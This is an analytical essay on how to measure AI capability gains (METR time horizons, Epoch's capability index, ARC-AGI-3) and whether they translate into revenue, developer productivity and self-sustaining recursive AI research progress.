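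METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if its tests include tasks too hard for the model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. METR (2026) added more tasks in January, but Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest, and its true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical accident. The data also have gaps because METR measures some models late and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

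Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that a model may clear it while being far from reliable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes with 50 per cent success, but only tasks lasting 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long, with 80 per cent success.

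METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter, and that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. This is good evidence that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't do just any two days of work.

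### Are eleven points on a capability index a small gain?

A capability index gives each model one score based on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. The best-known index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same curve as the Rasch model, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of questions. Each benchmark also has its own steepness, which determines how quickly its scores rise with the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and equal steps are meant to be equally impressive anywhere on it.

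Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 155.6 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 167. Over roughly the same months, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. It looks as if a 7 per cent rise in ability turned almost complete failure into a good score.

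The 7 per cent figure is meaningless because the index has no true zero. The 11-point gain is more than a quarter of the roughly 41-point rise since GPT-4, and it took a sixth of the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. If that still holds, an 11-point gain makes the time horizon nearly five times as long.

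The leap on ARC-AGI-3 also reflects the shape of the scoring curve. A benchmark on which each index point multiplies the odds of success by 1.67 would show exactly the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent. A model at 160 would score 4.5 per cent, one at 163 would score 18 per cent, and one at 170 would score 89 per cent. On a benchmark this steep, in Epoch AI's words, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". Steep benchmarks also attract attention when scores on them jump. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark often start near zero, where large differences in ability hardly show.

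Part of the leap may come from the harness, the software that passes a model the state of an ARC-AGI-3 game and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. The 62.7 per cent comes from the standard harness. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, says Astra scored above 96 per cent in a configuration that preserved its memory, even with its reasoning effort turned off. It also says an earlier OpenAI model went from about 8 to 38 per cent when only the harness changed. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but the effect is plausible for games in which a player has to remember what it has discovered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own.

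### What the newest models add

By November 2026, Epoch had recalculated its index. Globaia reports scores on the new version of 122 for GPT-4 and 174 for the new leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores shift with each recalculation, so the difference between 174 and Astra's earlier score of 167 does not reliably measure two months' progress.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* give the company's results for the new model and its predecessor. The last column shows how many times the odds of success rose:

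| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 times |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 1.5 times |
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 times |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 times |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 times |

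Scores rose six points on computer use and fourteen on programming, but the odds of success rose by a similar factor on both. Robot control improved far more in both points and odds. A single index number hides these large differences between tasks, and someone who saw only the robot scores could easily mistake an uneven improvement for a large improvement on all tasks.

Scores on the index have been rising faster. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth nearly doubled in 2024. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and found that the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. At the faster rate, a gain of eleven points takes less than five months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic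 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether such leaps were real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of tasks that larger models could do and small ones could not. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher. Nobody could have predicted that rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Many people took this as a sign that even larger models might gain dangerous abilities without warning.

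In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92 per cent of the reported jumps on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. Steady progress can produce a jump under such a method because the chances of getting each part of an answer right multiply. A model that gets each character of a ten-character answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per character, it gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image-recognition models by scoring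 them harshly.

Wei's team had mentioned this possibility but doubted that it explained every case, and later work partly supported them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even when scoring gave partial credit, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until they became good enough at predicting text, and then began to improve. Schaeffer's explanation probably covers most of the early examples, but it does not rule out abilities that start abruptly.

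### When does the world give partial credit?

Partial credit is the better measure for forecasting, because it shows progress before the first complete success, but it can still be the wrong measure of impact. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person, and a proof with one false step proves nothing unless someone can repair it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a new model was the first to finish a long simulated exercise on a computer network. The number of stages completed can rise steadily for years before any model finishes such an exercise, but an organisation defending a real network cares a great deal about whether a model finishes or only comes close.

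Most work is still useful when part of it is wrong. An editor can fix a clumsy paragraph, and a programmer can use nine functions that work and rewrite the tenth. In such work, a model's value rises gradually with its accuracy, and jumps only if people no longer need to check the results.

Retrying can also make up for low accuracy if success is easy to recognise. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. Real attempts are less independent, and a model that fails once is quite likely to fail again. Zhao notes that in METR's data, a model's repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if they had been independent.

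Marcus's complaint about the 50 per cent bar is justified when nobody can check the result or undo the damage, such as when an agent moves money or changes a live system without supervision. It applies much less to a mathematician who can test each proposed proof with a program, or to an attacker who needs only one attempt to work.

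## Have gains in AI ability changed the economy and research in proportion?

A customer who keeps paying for a model presumably finds its answers worth more than they cost, even with the mistakes. Revenue is therefore a rough measure of how useful AI has become, and it has grown very fast. It is harder to tell how much of that growth comes from better models, or to tell how much more work customers get done using AI.

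### Ten times the revenue for fifteen points

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, compared the leading developer's revenue with its models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, or about 17 per cent per point. Fifteen points is roughly a year's progress, so if the better models caused the growth, a fairly ordinary gain in ability had a large effect on revenue.

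The ratio may be too steep, because it matches the record of one unusually successful company. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, partly because it was overtaking OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) avoids this problem by combining the two companies' revenue. Their combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, the combined run rate rose tenfold for every 17 to 23 points.

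Even this slower rate doesn't show that ability causes revenue. The index and revenue rose steadily over the same few years, but so did the number of customers, the range of products and the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project mentions two other influences, profit margins and the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers rather than train models. It also expects Anthropic's growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

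Comparing the two companies within one year is useful because both sold models near the top of the index. The figures below come from the companies or from unnamed people who know their finances, so they should count as unaudited. The first two figures for Anthropic are inferred from growth rates reported in the press.

| Revenue in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |
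| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
| Third quarter | $10 billion | about $17 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, and OpenAI's by 75 per cent. Ability can't explain most of that difference. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) quotes an investor who credits Anthropic's early focus on business customers. Accounting also affects the comparison, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report.

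That kind of difference can greatly change a headline figure. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, but the company told investors that month that its run rate was about $50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a blog post about a Wall Street Journal story, says the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2, since then. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a run rate of $81 billion in the filing for its stock market listing and warned that growth might slow.

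Customers also move quickly between models, according to the blog. OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two companies rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after GPT-6 came out, then fell to around 35 per cent. This resembles Rosen's example of singers, in which a slightly better performer takes most of the market while adding little to the audience's enjoyment. A company's revenue can therefore depend heavily on a small lead in ability even if total spending on AI does not.

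Revenue is also weak evidence about the economy as a whole. The two companies' run rates in the autumn added up to about 0.1 per cent of world output. Their customers may gain much more than they pay, but showing that requires evidence of what the customers produce.

### From lines of code to finished software

Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to find when each developer adopted an AI tool, then matched that developer with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They drew the comparison group from the year before because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

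The study covers three generations of tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three:

| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
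| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Newer AI coding tools raised commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Both increases were larger than those from automatic completion alone, which raised commits by 40 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Even so, most of the gain in code written did not carry through to releases.

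Demirer and colleagues explain this with a version of Kremer's O-ring idea in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as reviewing changes. They estimate how easily one can replace the other, and find that it is very hard: the "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, where zero would mean no replacement at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, a stage with AI output *A* and human effort *H* produces

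(½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

*A* and *H* both start at 1, so output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26 per cent, and no further increase in *A* can raise it above that. But if *A* is already ten, doubling *H* almost doubles output. On this account, even an enormous gain in writing code has less effect than a modest gain in the work people still do could have. AI's effects could rise suddenly if models learned to do that work.

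The researchers also examined four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they were starting a busy period. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching each adopter with a developer who was active at the same point, and they checked their method on coding tools that don't use AI. They had little direct evidence about quality, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain.

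A study using a different method also found a small effect on output. It trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits (*Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, 2026). The study estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

### A company that set out to double its output

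*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of private code that Demirer's team mostly could not see. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The study covers the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

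Ten months after the announcement, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised the number of pull requests by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave an average effect nearer 15 per cent, though they probably understate gains that grow with experience.

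The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by a program rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company had eased the human bottleneck partly by letting AI do the reviewing, and the study can't show whether this will cause problems later.

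The gain also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Adopting AI had no clear effect in code from before 2022.

He and colleagues also tested whether better models caused the increase. They looked for a jump after each of three major releases, then repeated the test for an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from the effects of practice and heavier use. They regard their results as an upper limit for the industry, because few companies are so well prepared to use AI.

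### Few signs in company profits

Surveys of other businesses show a similar gap between individual work and final results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive. But only 37 per cent report any effect on their organisation's earnings, the same share as a year before, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* (2026). McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

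People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the first figure may be too high. The second is the share of companies that report an effect on earnings, so it could stay at 37 per cent even if that effect doubled at every one of them. Real gains can also fail to raise profits, because competing companies that all become more efficient may have to pass the savings on to customers.

The US Census Bureau asks a large, representative sample of businesses whether they use AI at all. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026, with 20 to 23 per cent expecting to use it within six months. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, reports that the share rose from 4.6 per cent in early 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025.

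The figures do not establish that adoption nearly doubled that autumn, because the survey question changed in November 2025. It had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" but now asked about any business function, so a company that used AI only for its accounts could say yes (Federal Reserve, 2026). The survey also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that those firms had 32 per cent of the employees, but neither figure measures how much they used it.

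### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect this kind of delay. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn what the products are good for, and organisations rearrange their work. Better models directly speed up only the first of these steps.

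Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, laid out the factory in the order of the work, and retrained their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be even slower in safety-critical fields such as medicine, because people must first see how a system behaves in practice.

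Their essay also favors the cultural explanation of human power. They argue that the important kind of power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people owe this ability mostly to technology and institutions. They see AI as another such technology, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They doubt that even very advanced AI would greatly outperform such people at tasks like forecasting elections, where much of the outcome is unpredictable for anyone.

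Critics first object that adoption is not slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to an earlier figure, from a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. They noted that this use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours. A chatbot also needs no new equipment, unlike the first personal computers, so trying one takes much less commitment.

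The second and more serious reply is that AI could do the reorganising itself, whereas companies had to reorganise around electric motors. AI systems that could do nearly all of a person's work could review their own code, train their own replacements and run a new company without waiting for an old one to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that technology and institutions made humans powerful then makes AI look more dangerous, because such systems could build technology and run institutions too. They would answer that people can refuse to hand over control, but competition may put those who refuse at a disadvantage.

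In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project found that much of their disagreement was about what AI will be able to do. They agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, but that AI able to do almost everything people do would not be one if it arrived soon. The software studies fit the first point well but offer little evidence about the second, because people were still reviewing, releasing and choosing the software.

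### When one improvement leads to another

AI companies face fewer barriers to adoption than other businesses because they build the models and can use them before anyone else. If better models speed up AI research, the next improvement could come sooner. Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's atomic pile applies here. A chain of improvements can keep growing if each one leads, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement, but it dies out if the average is slightly below one.

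The pile also shows that growth depends on how long each round takes. When a uranium atom splits, more than 99 per cent of the new neutrons appear at once, but about 0.65 per cent appear seconds later. With *k* at 1.0006, the immediate neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone, so each increase depended on the late ones and the count took two minutes to double. If *k* had been 1.01, the immediate neutrons would have been enough and the count would have doubled in well under a second.

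A round of AI self-improvement, which includes having an idea, testing it and training a new model, can take months. The AI Futures Project recently changed its forecasting model to include the training needed to use a software improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. A group of companies that learn from one another could also be self-amplifying even if no company would be on its own.

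The comparison with a reactor leaves out that good ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this effect. They measure algorithmic efficiency, *A*, by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. If the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stay fixed, the yearly percentage growth of *A* is proportional to

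*A*^(*E* − 1),

where *E* combines the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If *E* is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples. If *E* is 1.5, it doubles. At exactly 1 it stays the same, which still means exponential progress. So whereas a reactor dies out below its threshold, AI would go on improving, but at a falling rate. Cunningham and colleagues call the situation above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration".

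### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the capability index. They assume that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, because both have been roughly tripling each year. For better AI to supply all that extra effort, each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

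Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. From this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9 per cent, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

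The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because writing code is only part of research. That makes 9 per cent a generous estimate. The 15 per cent requirement is much less certain, since it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. If research effort still triples each year, these are the requirements they imply:

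| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The last row would reverse their conclusion, because 9 per cent would then be more than enough. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement again. Their result suggests that the feedback could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

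Even a self-sustaining acceleration might end quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that process became a thousand times as efficient, overall efficiency would less than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work where AI can easily check its results. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, so the economy changes little.

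### What AI companies report about their own research

Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' own measurements. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched human researchers. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

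These figures show that the companies rely on AI much more than before, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. Demirer's team found a 17-fold rise in lines of code alongside a 30 per cent rise in releases, so an eightfold rise in lines could mean very little. OpenAI's figure measures what the company puts into research, and a tiny share may still be small after rising a hundredfold. The comparison of decisions is more informative, because choosing what to try next is one of the jobs that people might otherwise have to keep doing.

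In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up from AI rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. The AI Futures Project treats this as evidence of rapid growth, while allowing for bias. But the first figure is the median answer of 30 heavy users, and the second is a different kind of average. The second survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's long-term trend on the capability index. Taken at face value, the surveys imply that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months because the model was unusually good. Outside the company, METR surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4- to twofold.

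### Revenue pays for the next model

Better models can also speed up AI progress by earning money, which companies spend on more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their theory but don't estimate its strength, partly because it works more slowly. The revenue figures allow a very rough estimate, on a scale where 1 is the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Nine per cent per point gives the research feedback a strength of about 0.56. If better models caused all of the two companies' revenue growth (a tenfold rise per 23 points), and spending on computers rose in proportion to revenue, the revenue feedback would add about 0.65, bringing the total above 1.

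If better models caused only half of that growth, the total would be about 0.89 and the acceleration would not sustain itself. So how fast AI will improve depends partly on why revenue has grown. The calculation assumes that companies can buy chips and electricity as fast as they can pay for them, and it leaves out the extra research they could do with more computers.

Investors currently pay for much of this expansion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Expectations about future models can therefore increase the supply of computers before those models earn anything, and a few disappointing quarters could reduce that supply even if the models keep improving.
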